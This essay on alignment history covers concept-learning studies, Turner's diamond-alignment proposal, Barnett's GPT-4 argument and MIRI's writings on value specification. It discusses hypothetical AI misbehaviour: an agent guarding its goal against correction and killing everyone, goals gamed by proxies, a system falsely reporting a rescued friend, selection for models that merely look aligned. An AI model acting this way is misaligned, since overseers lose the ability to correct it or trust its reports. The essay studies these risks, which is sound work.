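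This natural abstraction hypothesis explains why different networks, trained only to predict, often contain something that responds to trees. It may be a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Wentworth expected human values to be learnable in a similar way. He pointed out that trees, like human values, are an untidy result of evolution, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

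A system can contain a concept without our being able to find it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but you couldn't point to the part where the values are. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, addresses a small version of this problem. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, and a glider is a pattern that travels across the grid. The rules don't include gliders, so a program given only the rules has to pick them out from the cells. The center takes this as a model for finding "strawberry" in a description of the world in terms of quantum fields, or for finding concepts in an AI system.

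If Wentworth is right, a trained network is a much better place to look than the molecular simulation. But he also wrote that nobody knew what kind of thing a representation of human values would be, and that researchers might not recognise one if they saw it. A representation of diamonds is easier to find, because people can show the network diamonds and see which activations change.

### How closely do models' object concepts match people's?

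Because people can't write down their concepts, researchers study them by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. With enough answers, they can give each object a short list of numbers that predicts the choices, then do the same for a model and compare. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) collected 4.7 million such judgements from models about 1,854 natural objects. Sixty-six numbers per object were enough to capture the pattern. People could recognise a meaning in most of the 66, and the objects fell into clusters much like those in human judgements. The numbers also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to people's but not identical.

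Ratings of pairs of words give a rougher but more direct comparison. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) had models rate how closely related the two objects were in each of the 2,211 possible pairs of 67 objects. They compared the models' ratings with the average ratings of eight people, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the people and 0 if there is no relation.

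| Model | All pairs | Same category (cow, goat) | Different categories (cow, phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |
| GloVe | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.626 |

Newer models in the table usually did better, though GPT-5.2 did worse than its smaller version. Surprisingly, GloVe, a 2014 list of word vectors based on which words tend to occur near each other, did better than GPT-3.5 and nearly as well as GPT-4. GloVe can't hold a conversation or explain what a cow is, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model has the kind of concept you would want to build a goal on.

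The models were also less consistent than people between words and pictures. GPT-5-mini's ratings of object names correlated at 0.625 with its ratings of photographs of the same objects, and at only 0.478 when the pictures showed the objects cropped on a grey background. Human ratings of the names correlated at 0.729 with a model of how other people judge images. If an agent's idea of a diamond depends on whether it reads the word or sees the stone, it matters which of the two defines its goal.

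Earlier models showed a stronger form of this. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 in several ways. Similarities based on the features it listed for objects explained 78% of the variation in people's judgements about which of two objects was more like a third, but its direct similarity ratings for pairs of objects explained only 14%. People's concepts stayed much the same across methods. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words, and found close agreement on matters such as emotion but less on how things feel, smell or move. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its extra training on images.

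Systems built for a narrower job still have some gaps. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text and images into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The models that handle both text and images agreed with people's comparisons of images 58.5% to 63.5% of the time. They did worst on comparisons of texts, where some agreed with people less than 50% of the time, though the test included only 100 such comparisons.

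In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), a model trained on human odd-one-out choices predicted 61.7% of new choices correctly. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model could exceed about 66.7% because people don't always agree with each other, so this score was close to the best possible. The researchers then used the model to teach other vision models, whose scores showed relative increases of 21% to 74%. Those networks could clearly learn human-like concepts that ordinary training hadn't fully produced.

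The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that different networks should arrive at the same concepts. A study of a few vision networks, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices for a network and found that it relied more on visual properties such as colour and texture than people do. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, then compared 162 networks on 22,248 photographs. They broke down each network's representation of image similarity into 50 dimensions, 8,100 in all, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, where 0 is no more than chance. Even separate runs of the analysis on the same network typically scored only 0.84.

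Raters could interpret nearly all the widely shared dimensions, and labelled 80% of them as wholly or partly about meaning (animals or food, for example). They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions. Networks with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. Architecture, size and accuracy made no reliable difference, as you would expect if the concepts come from the world rather than the network's design.

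That is fairly good evidence for Wentworth's idea, but Mahner and colleagues also found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.08) between how widely networks share a dimension and how much it contributes to a network's overall representation of similarity. So a network also has many dimensions that other networks don't share, and these contribute just as much. This matters for diamonds because a goal might be tied to one of the unshared dimensions.

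These experiments all use ordinary objects, so a model that groups diamonds with rubies and not with cows will do well. They don't test the unfamiliar cases that a powerful agent would reach. An agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring arrangement of matter will consider arrangements no person has ever seen, and two concepts that match on every stone in a jeweller's window could differ on those. Agreement on moral questions is a separate issue, since moral concepts have many more borderline cases than the concept of diamond.

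### Getting an agent to pursue it

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, proposed a way to get from the concept of diamond to the motive using ordinary training methods. First, a large network picks up the concept by training on text and images. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them. After that, the trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond.

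Gradient descent strengthens whatever in the network distinguishes the rewarded cases from the others. The network already has a compact representation of diamond, so Turner expects the easiest change to be a link from "diamond nearby" to "approach". At this stage the agent doesn't know that it is in training, so it can't be pretending. Later the trainers add harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end. They also reward the agent for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over a certain two, and penalize it for choosing the two, which teaches it to prefer the larger expected number, 2.5. In Turner's story, the agent eventually becomes clever enough to understand its own training, and it protects its goal because it sees that losing the goal would lead to fewer diamonds. It then kills everyone and makes diamonds, which counts as a success because the only aim was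 to make diamonds.

Nobody in this story has to define a diamond or find the concept inside the network. The agent seeks typical diamonds, and whether carbon-14 counts hardly matters if it is making large amounts of the ordinary kind. This is an advance on AIXI-atomic, whose goal failed completely when one assumption about physics turned out to be wrong. It also changes the problem. Turner says he wants an agent that makes a lot of diamond among other things, not a maximizer, which he considers extremely hard and unnatural to produce. Yudkowsky wanted a program that makes about as much diamond as physics allows, because writing one would show that people know how to aim a mind exactly.

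The main reply is that training on examples of diamonds may produce an agent that pursues something else outside training. In the early stages, the agent is rewarded only when it is next to a diamond. An agent that aims to increase the amount of diamond in the world would do well, but so would one that aims to be close to diamonds, or one that aims for sparkling cut stones, if the trainers used those. If each agent were then given a factory, the first might fill warehouses with grey industrial diamond. The second might collect the world's diamonds around itself and never make another. The third might switch to cubic zirconia, unless the trainers had penalised it for approaching some during training. Human evolution is the usual precedent for learned goals that diverge from the intended one.

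Turner suggests using more decoys. Trainers would look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then change the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. Their task is easier than that of the Outcome Pump's owner, who had to think of every bad future, because they only have to rule out concepts the network already has. But they would need tools that can find those concepts, and they would have to use the penalties to teach the difference between making diamonds and standing near them, as well as between diamonds and sapphires.

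Even when everything goes well, Turner's finished agent has several motives. It is driven to acquire diamonds, see them and be near them, and also to seek power, reward, victory in games and, weakly, human approval. Turner expects the drive to acquire diamonds to prevail because training has reinforced it most often. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* pointed out that this depends on whatever the network learns first remaining dominant. In very large networks, each update is small and may strengthen every motive that fits the reward, not just the dominant one. The harder tasks also reward whatever helps the agent solve mazes and win at chess, and the drive to acquire diamonds is not guaranteed to prevail when a much smarter version of the agent resolves its conflicting motives.

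Another worry is that the agent might look for things that fool its own concept of diamond, as a powerful broom would exploit an error in its score. Turner thinks it would have no reason to. Somebody who enjoys spending time with friends doesn't look for a way to trick himself into feeling that he is with them, because he can see that the plan would leave him daydreaming alone. In the same way, an agent that judges plans by their predicted results can see that a trick would produce no diamonds. This seems right when the agent can tell the trick from the real thing, but it doesn't help if the agent's concept is slightly off. An agent whose concept of diamond includes cubic zirconia would judge that a plan to fill the universe with cubic zirconia would produce diamonds.

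The rebinding problem also remains in a new form. Turner lists as an open question what happens when an agent that believed it was a robot realises it is a program spread across a server farm. It would understand its situation, but a motive to be "near" diamonds might no longer apply to anything.

Wentworth was less hopeful about this stage than about the learning of concepts. Any data people collect on what they want is only a stand-in for it, so a network that models the data perfectly will learn the stand-in, including the mistakes people make when they give feedback. He thought a network might use its existing model of human values as a short cut for predicting the feedback. The feedback would have to be good enough for the short cut to help, but too noisy for the network to work out exactly how people had produced it. He wasn't sure any data would meet both conditions. He also worried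 that if people kept the systems that seemed to behave well, they would select for systems that are good at looking right.

Wentworth estimated in 2020 that if a network does represent human values simply, this path has a 10% to 20% chance of leading to an aligned system. Multiplying that by the 70% chance he gave to the network having such a representation yields 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. Language models have since made the 70% look low, but raising it to 100% would bring the result to only 10% to 20%.

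## What did Matthew Barnett say GPT-4 had changed?

Wentworth's estimate treats learning human values and being motivated by them as separate steps. In April 2023, people on LessWrong were arguing about whether GPT-4's success at the first step should make anyone more hopeful about alignment. Barnett opened his comment with a "very rough caricature" of the exchange, in which critics say GPT-4 easily learned the common sense that Yudkowsky had made sound very hard to get into a machine. MIRI's side replies that pointing an AI in any chosen direction is 99% of the problem, and choosing the right values to point it at is the other 1%.

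Barnett thought the exchange didn't address whether a machine could give people a usable procedure for telling good outcomes from bad ones. He remembered MIRI saying such a procedure would be hard to build, and he thought GPT-4 came close to being one.

### The argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. MIRI's researchers expected two separate problems to be hard. One was to build an explicit function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as accurately as an average person. The other was to get an AI to care about maximising that function.
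2. When someone asks GPT-4 in plain language whether an outcome is good or bad, its answers come close to an average person's, and in practice they work as an approximation of what people value.
3. Building the function is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers expected.
4. If one part of a problem proves easier than expected and the rest is no harder, the whole problem is easier than expected.
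5. So MIRI's researchers should now think alignment somewhat easier than they did.

Barnett doesn't state step 4, but his argument needs it, and it doesn't settle how much anyone should change their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2015 someone gave a 50% chance of solving value identification in time and an independent 10% chance of solving motivation. That makes a 5% chance of solving both. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 95%, the chance of solving both becomes 9.5%. This person's estimate has nearly doubled, but they still put the chance of failure at 90.5%. Someone who had given value identification a 90% chance from the start would only go from 9% to 9.5%. So a person at MIRI could accept the whole argument and remain very pessimistic, and the size of the update depends heavily on what that person expected before.

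So the first premise, a claim about what people at MIRI used to think, matters most. Barnett supported it with MIRI's repeated emphasis on the complexity of value and with a literal reading of Soares's 2017 talk. He asked why anyone would have made a fuss about complexity if nobody had expected value identification to be hard. One commenter instead recalled Yudkowsky saying years earlier that value identification was the "easy part", and that getting an AI to care was something like ten times harder. The commenter added that the easy part could still be somewhat difficult.

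Barnett's claim is narrower than the one his opponents often answered. He agreed that MIRI had never thought a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values, and he complained that MIRI's critics often attributed this view to it. He also wrote that he was not claiming GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. In a later comment on the same page, Barnett made the stronger argument that chatbots do what people ask and don't merely understand it, but his 2023 argument doesn't depend on this. Even there he claimed only that people should update their views significantly, and he granted that alignment might become very difficult above some level of intelligence.

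### The human standard

Barnett used "adequate" to mean about as good as humans. He did not require a machine to judge outcomes vastly better than people can. He was a little unsure whether GPT-4 had met this standard. In the original comment, he described its accuracy as "approaching" that of an average human. In a reply further down, he wrote that it was probably not at human level yet but that a successor soon would be, and that such a model might even be a bit more ethical than the average person.

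Nobody used to know how to put an average person's judgement into a program. When another commenter asked for evidence that people had expected this to be hard, Barnett quoted Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so the programmer has to define it, and the definition must ultimately come down to mathematical operations and addresses in the computer's memory. A language model is, in a way, a definition of this kind. It judges whether a life sounds happy by doing billions of multiplications and additions, which nobody had to write out by hand. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value only rules out "extremely naive" approaches, such as coding a utility function from scratch, and has little bearing on whether alignment is hard once a machine can learn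 values from data.

The human standard applies to outcomes that somebody describes and asks about, not to what happens when a powerful program searches through millions of possible outcomes for the one that gets the best verdict. Barnett listed "edge instantiation" among the difficulties MIRI had discussed at length. The term refers to the tendency of the highest-scoring way to meet a goal to be extreme and peculiar, as with the broom that keeps pouring for the last tenth of a percent. A commenter joked that a smarter AI optimising for whatever the language model approves of would convert the Earth into a nonsense word that was known to make earlier GPT models misbehave. Good answers to ordinary questions are therefore evidence about one part of value identification, but edge instantiation was another part by Barnett's own account.

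### Answers given "out loud"

Barnett put so much weight on GPT-4's ability to identify valuable outcomes "out loud", in writing, because a program can't use concepts inside a network if nobody can find them. If you can describe an outcome to a model and get back a verdict in English, you have a scoring function, a procedure that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. He expected that later models would also accept images, and that people could "literally just ask" one whether an outcome was good.

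The owner of the Outcome Pump could have typed into GPT-4 that the gas main explodes and their mother's body flies clear of the building, and GPT-4 would have answered that this was a terrible outcome. They wouldn't have needed to define "mother" or to foresee explosions and forbid them. The same approach would have worked for the fall from the second-storey window, as long as someone or something described that future to the model before it happened.

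Giving a verdict is also behaviour, and training can distort it, as with the grocery program's praise for expensive cheese. So Barnett's second premise assumes that developers had got GPT-4 to report its knowledge fairly candidly, at least where people could check the answers. That is a modest success in directing what a system does, but it is far short of getting a system to follow its own verdicts while pursuing another goal.

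### The missing hook

Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, made the most detailed objections in the thread. He asked people to picture an AI whose understanding of human values consists of 4,000 unlabelled nodes among the trillion in its world-model. He argued that if nobody can find those nodes, their existence doesn't directly help. He thought Barnett had left out the "hook" needed to connect them to the AI's motivation.

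Barnett answered that his proposal didn't require searching inside the network, because you can ask GPT-4 what to do in your situation and read the reply. He thought it gave good ethical advice in most realistic situations. He conceded that this isn't the same as motivating GPT-4 to act on human values, and said his original comment had already allowed for this. His answer deals with the difficulty of finding the nodes that represent human values, but it doesn't try to show how to make an AI act on them.

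The two problems are related, though. Byrnes suggested that an explicit function for human values might be a useful first step towards a hook, because a program could search the world-model for nodes that match it. Engineers could have GPT-4 label 10,000 described scenes as good or bad, then look inside another network for activity that matches the labels. But they might find the network's representation of what GPT-4 would approve of, which would match the labels at least as well as its representation of what is good. Still, a search with 10,000 labels is more likely to succeed than one with none, which gives some support to Barnett's view that solving value identification makes the rest of the problem easier.

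Byrnes also described a shortcut similar to a plan of his own. You say "magic words", such as "human values", while pressing a button that connects whatever becomes active in the network to its motivation. He guessed that AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to set and carry out its own tasks, would work in much the same way, since its goal was a sentence in English.

Byrnes and Barnett disagreed partly because they expected different kinds of future machines. Byrnes told Barnett that he didn't think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in all areas, would look like GPT-4. In his later essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that the AGI he has in mind is more like MuZero than like language models in ways that matter for safety. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by trial and error, planning with a model of each game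 that it had learned. Such a system pursues a reward and might never learn to give candid advice in English unless someone trained it to. If AGI is like that, a chatbot's good answers are weaker evidence about the machines that worry Byrnes, although people could still use the chatbot to judge such a machine's proposed actions.

### Values that survive reflection

Another commenter objected that Barnett had ignored reflective stability, which is whether a system keeps its values when it examines them and can change them. The commenter considered this a huge part of why value identification is hard. It is also a reason to distrust early tests, because nobody can see what a system's values become under reflection until it is quite intelligent.

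Someone else in the discussion said Barnett's summary had missed an argument in a recent post by Soares, *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* (2023). Soares wrote that an AI's eventual behaviour depends on what it decides it would rather do on reflection, once it is powerful enough not to have to listen to anyone. He thought this was much harder to influence than what the AI does when people tell or train it to do something. He divided the problem into getting an AI to "really deeply care" about a chosen X, and choosing an X that is actually good. He thought the first part held the "lion's share" of the difficulty.

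Barnett replied that he didn't understand what reflective stability had to do with complexity. He wrote that reflective stability seemed hard for any values, and asked why people had talked about the complexity of human values if reflective stability was the real difficulty. The commenter answered that complexity is part of why value is *fragile*, meaning that a small loss can ruin the whole. Barnett countered that MIRI had listed complexity and fragility as separate theses.

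Barnett is right that simple goals have this problem too, since the diamond maximiser has to keep its goal when it learns about protons. But complexity can make the problem worse. Suppose each essential part of a system's values has a 99% chance of surviving a period of reflection, independently of the others. A goal with one part then has a 99% chance of surviving intact, a goal with ten parts about 90%, and a goal with a hundred parts about 37%. This calculation assumes the parts are separate, and they might not be. A system that cared about "whatever people want" would have only one part to preserve, however complicated people are. Barnett emphasised simple pointers like this more in 2024.

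The objection also applies more to a machine that acts than to one that answers questions. People can keep asking a fixed copy of GPT-4 about outcomes without changing its weights. The copy's first reaction to a hard moral question might differ from the view it would reach after long thought, but the same is true of the average person, and Barnett was asking only for an average person's judgement.

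### Does anyone need a blueprint for utopia?

Byrnes accepted that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones "in-distribution", meaning on cases like those in its training data. He thought people at MIRI would be more interested in what kind of utopia an AI would be motivated to build. He found it very unclear whether GPT-4 would reach the same conclusions as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer.

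Barnett called this "pretty much just moving the goalposts". He argued that very few people, if any, could say how to build a utopia either. He thought the original claim had been that human values are hard to identify because all their nuances are hard to extract from human brains, and that the new claim was that they are hard to identify because nobody knows how to design a perfect future.

Byrnes, who warned that he was half-defending a position he partly disagreed with, replied by citing Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). In it Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays one excellent experience until the end of time, as far as it can reach in the universe. He argued that most goal-directed systems would behave roughly this way, exploring only as much as was efficient and then sticking with the best thing they had found. He thought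 the human wish for novelty for its own sake was an accident of evolution, which other minds would have no particular reason to share.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't require them to be about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also describes a machine that makes genuine discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admitted that he didn't know whether such a machine was possible. He concluded, "A single blow and all value shatters", but added that this was true only of some blows.

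Barnett's charge is therefore unfair as an account of the history. In 2009, fourteen years before GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky was writing about the far future and about goals that a machine pursues to the extreme. But his 2007 story of the burning building covers a few minutes and an outcome that any neighbour could judge. GPT-4 does well on cases like that, which is relevant to the 2007 story even if it doesn't settle the claims he made in 2009.

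The examples in *Value is Fragile* are also less of a problem for Barnett than they first appear. Someone who couldn't design a utopia can still see that replaying one experience for ever would be a dreadful waste of a universe. Yudkowsky counted on his readers seeing this at once, and a language model trained on human writing should agree. The unconscious discoverers are a harder case, because their civilisation might look splendid from the outside, and a judge who doesn't know whether anyone in it is conscious can't tell whether it is worth having. An average person doesn't know how to settle that, so a function that is as good as an average person could approve a future with no conscious beings in it.

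Barnett's main answer was that nobody needs an AI to build a utopia straight away. Common-sense morality already rules out doing anything "crazy and irreversible", such as killing everyone, and an AI that followed it would work out with people what future to aim for. Perhaps surprisingly, Soares supports him on this in a footnote to his post, where he tells readers not to attempt a flourishing civilisation on the first try. He wanted the first powerful AI to do some minimal task that would end the immediate danger and give humanity time to reflect. If that is the plan, the first systems don't need correct opinions about the far future, and it is a bit odd to fault GPT-4 for lacking them.

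Carlsmith has since developed a similar answer at greater length. He accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world with almost nothing of value. He thinks people should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. In his view, a motive to refuse certain *actions* can be imperfect, or even rather alien, and still be good enough. An image classifier can be useful for sorting photographs of cats without classifying every possible picture as people would. But Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in machines smarter than people, and he admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that those motives don't rule out.

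Common sense is also less clear about drastic acts than Barnett's example suggests. Everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't kill all the humans, but people may disagree about whether it should wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Doing so would be irreversible and might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, so a rule against drastic steps would conflict with a rule about saving lives. A careful adviser would tell people to discuss it first, which is what Barnett had in mind, and GPT-4 could give that advice.

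Byrnes was mostly persuaded on this point. He thought it at least plausible, perhaps 50% likely, that if alignment research kept progressing, people could make a powerful AI that tries to be helpful and follows norms while doing science better than any human. He was much more pessimistic overall, for other reasons. Barnett's reply also begins with a large condition, "If we actually got AI to follow common-sense morality", and whether an AI follows morality depends on its motivation.

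## Had MIRI said that specifying human values was hard?

Barnett's argument rests on his claim that MIRI's researchers expected value identification to be hard in its own right. The old essays, talks and papers are hard to interpret on this point because they seldom distinguish a machine that can judge outcomes from one that pursues the good ones. In them, "specifying" or "loading" values usually means the whole process of giving a machine those values as its goal.

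MIRI's researchers may never have thought specifying human values was hard, or they may have thought it was hard but that other parts of alignment were harder. Or they may have thought it was hard only in machines weak enough to question safely. On this last view, a superintelligence would know what people value but might no longer have any reason to help them. GPT-4 is weak enough to question safely, so its good answers should surprise someone who held this view, but not someone who had never thought specification was hard.

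### Teaching a machine to recognise smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human being and wouldn't make such a silly mistake. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also complained that Yudkowsky cared more about drama than truth and had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of training by reward, with one kind of neural network.

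In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers had 200 photographs of woods, half of them with a camouflaged tank among the trees. They trained a neural network on 100 of the photographs, and it classified the other 100 perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

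In the same way, a network might learn to sort three smiles and a handful of frowns, cats, boats and cars correctly and still count a molecular smiley face as a smile, because nothing in the examples rules this out. There are 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256 black-and-white images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Hibbard would reject the molecular face at once, but Yudkowsky thought Hibbard would be relying on his own values, which the machine wouldn't have. More examples might not help with cases that nobody has met yet. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide that.

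Yudkowsky wrote that novices think the problem is forcing an AI to do what you want when it would rather do something else. He thought "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no set of training examples can fully specify. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI had always attributed 99% of the difficulty to motivation, and it is good evidence for Barnett's position.

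The essay describes another failure of specification in a passage that may look like support for MIRI. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard did manage to convey exactly what a smile is. The AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could only get smiles by pleasing people, but once it was powerful it would wire somebody's face into a permanent smile and start making copies. It would be pursuing the goal Hibbard taught it, but smiles were only a stand-in for what he wanted.

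The essay doesn't settle the matter in Barnett's favour either. Hibbard planned to use the recogniser directly as the machine's values, so Yudkowsky had no reason to ask how hard it would be to build a recogniser that people only consulted.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, went further in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, an account for beginners that retold the story of the burning building. He began with a friend who asked an assistant in India to find him a bike he could buy that day. The assistant sent bikes from all over the world, then expensive bikes in Oxford, then children's bikes, then bikes that needed repair. Muehlhauser wrote that a mind that hadn't evolved alongside ours would lack our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do." In his version of the fire, the owner finally asks for the mother to be sitting unharmed in a chair within ten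 minutes. Thirteen firemen rush in, one carries her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

Muehlhauser concluded that "we don't know what values to give an AI." This supports Barnett's reading, and the remark about common sense comes close to the cruder view that a clever machine wouldn't understand people. But *Value is Complex and Fragile* also allows that an AI with a complete map of your brain could, in principle, work out what you would say about any outcome. So even this popular version doesn't claim that every machine would fail to understand human values.

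### The genie and its critics

Some critics did think MIRI was predicting a machine that would be too intelligent to stop yet unable to understand what people meant. Richard Loosemore argued that an AI that couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about so much else that it could never become dangerous. On this view, any AI smart enough to be dangerous would also be smart enough to follow an instruction to be good.

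In his September 2013 answer, Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes, probably better than they did, but he thought it would come to understand them too late to help. People would write only a "seed", a much simpler program that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. You could tell the seed to adopt good values once it was clever enough to know what they were, but you would still have to put "good values" into its code in some form, and it would improve itself towards whatever you had actually written. The finished superintelligence could explain your mistake, but it would have no motive to correct it. You also couldn't ask it how to write the seed, because it wouldn't exist yet.

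A commenter on a paper by Loosemore explained Yudkowsky's view in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*. On this view, the AI would listen to people protesting about the dopamine drip and understand that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't care. This shows that well before GPT-4, people on both sides knew that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand human values.

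But Bensinger's essay also contains some of the clearest statements that specification was hard. He thought that getting a program to follow the real meaning of instructions might be at least as hard as programming the values themselves. Meaning might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and language might be messier than ethics. He worried that people would build a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. He also wrote that it is easy to set up feedback that rewards a machine for being smarter, but hard to do the same for better answers to ethical dilemmas.

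GPT-4 is relevant to that last claim because developers now reward language models for answers that raters prefer or that fit a list of written principles, and the models have learned to give sensible answers. Bensinger could reply that the raters' favourite answer isn't always the correct one, and that "excellent" meant something better than an average person. Even so, he was talking about machines that people could still correct, and he expected ethics to lag behind their other skills. An engineer who took the essay seriously in 2013 would not have expected an ordinary chatbot to usually give reasonable moral advice ten years later.

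### Value learning in 2015

Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that it is "not sufficient" for a machine to be intelligent enough to understand human intentions, because somebody also has to build it to pursue them. He pointed out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not conclude that contraception is wrong. The paper stated the position MIRI later took, eight years before Barnett's comment.

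Soares also thought that specifying by hand what to value was "difficult if not impossible". He used the same phrase for writing rules to recognise a cat in a video. Since trained systems can recognise cats, he hoped that a trained system could learn values too. "Impossible" therefore described specifying values by hand, as the owner of the Outcome Pump did, and did not mean that no machine could judge outcomes.

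Soares still expected the learning to go badly, in ways that now look dated. A system trained on real examples of happy people and of pointless suffering may classify human-shaped things that say they are happy as valuable, and build cheap animatronic dolls. To prevent this, the system would need to notice what its examples left unsettled and ask the programmers about it. But Soares imagined it asking about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, with the programmers losing interest before it asked whether the happy people need brains. A language model has been trained on enough text to guess that the question about brains matters more than the one about wind.

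Soares had considered that too. He wrote that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information it needed to work this out. The hard part would be getting it to use what it knew "in exactly the right way". The design he sketched labels part of the world-model as the operator, extracts the operator's preferences from it, and uses them to rate outcomes. One danger is that the system would change the operator to make the preferences easier to satisfy. Another is that it might judge preferences only by what the operator observes. If you asked it to hide a friend who was in danger, it could abandon the friend, spend the money it saved on making your life nicer, and report that the friend was safe. If you believed the report, you might well prefer this outcome to a real rescue.

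This shows that Soares expected trouble even after a machine had learned a good deal about human values. He still called value learning critically important, because other precautions only prevent disaster, while value learning could make success possible. But MIRI announced the paper in *New report* (2015) as the last of six major reports on its research agenda, so the institute didn't treat value learning as the whole of alignment.

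Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, defined the task as building superintelligences that *want* good outcomes. If a mind prefers a happy, varied civilisation to a universe full of paperclips, reversing a single sign would produce a second mind with the same beliefs that prefers the paperclips. Both minds know everything about happiness, so knowledge alone doesn't determine the preference. But his example of failure was again an AI that learns from labelled pictures of smiling people and later fills the universe with tiny faces. He still treated the problem of making an AI want the right thing as one of teaching it what the right thing was.

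Arbital, which Barnett quoted in 2024, has a page on value identification that describes the task as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from other outcomes. Another page explains what the complexity of value adds to the idea that an AI can have any goal. It argues that if good values were almost as simple to encode as a count of diamonds, building a nice AI might be fairly easy, even though most possible AIs aren't nice. It concludes that building one is hard because niceness "requires a lot of work to specify".

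This explains why people at MIRI kept bringing up complexity. They thought it made alignment harder than it would be if values were simple, and Barnett is right that a usable short reference to human values would weaken that argument. But the definition is about pinpointing outcomes *to an agent*, which could mean telling the agent about them or making it pursue them.

### Two lists of difficulties from 2016

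In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), MIRI researchers Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues named two major technical obstacles. The first was specifying the right kind of objective function, and the second was designing systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective isn't quite right. They wrote that to have "any hope of specifying our values", people would need systems that learn from experience what people want. This is strong evidence that MIRI did think specification was hard.

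Both obstacles on the list concern a system that pursues the objective it has been given. The list omits the case where training goes wrong and the system ends up with some other goal, which is what people now usually mean when they say that motivation is the hard part. Taylor and colleagues mention that MIRI's earlier agenda put "significant focus" on a separate line of research into designing systems that reliably pursue a given set of objectives. So MIRI did work on making a system pursue a chosen goal, but treated this as one of several problems rather than as nearly all of the difficulty.

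In his Stanford talk that May, Yudkowsky introduced the cauldron story by saying that the first difficulty was the mismatch between the robot's utility function and ours. On the page for the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) summed up the open problems by asking whether you could get a very powerful agent to move one strawberry onto a plate safely if you could formally specify its preferences. He assumes you can install any preferences you like, and he still doubts that you would know which ones to install. This is a very clear example, in Barnett's favor, of MIRI treating the choice of objective as a problem in itself.

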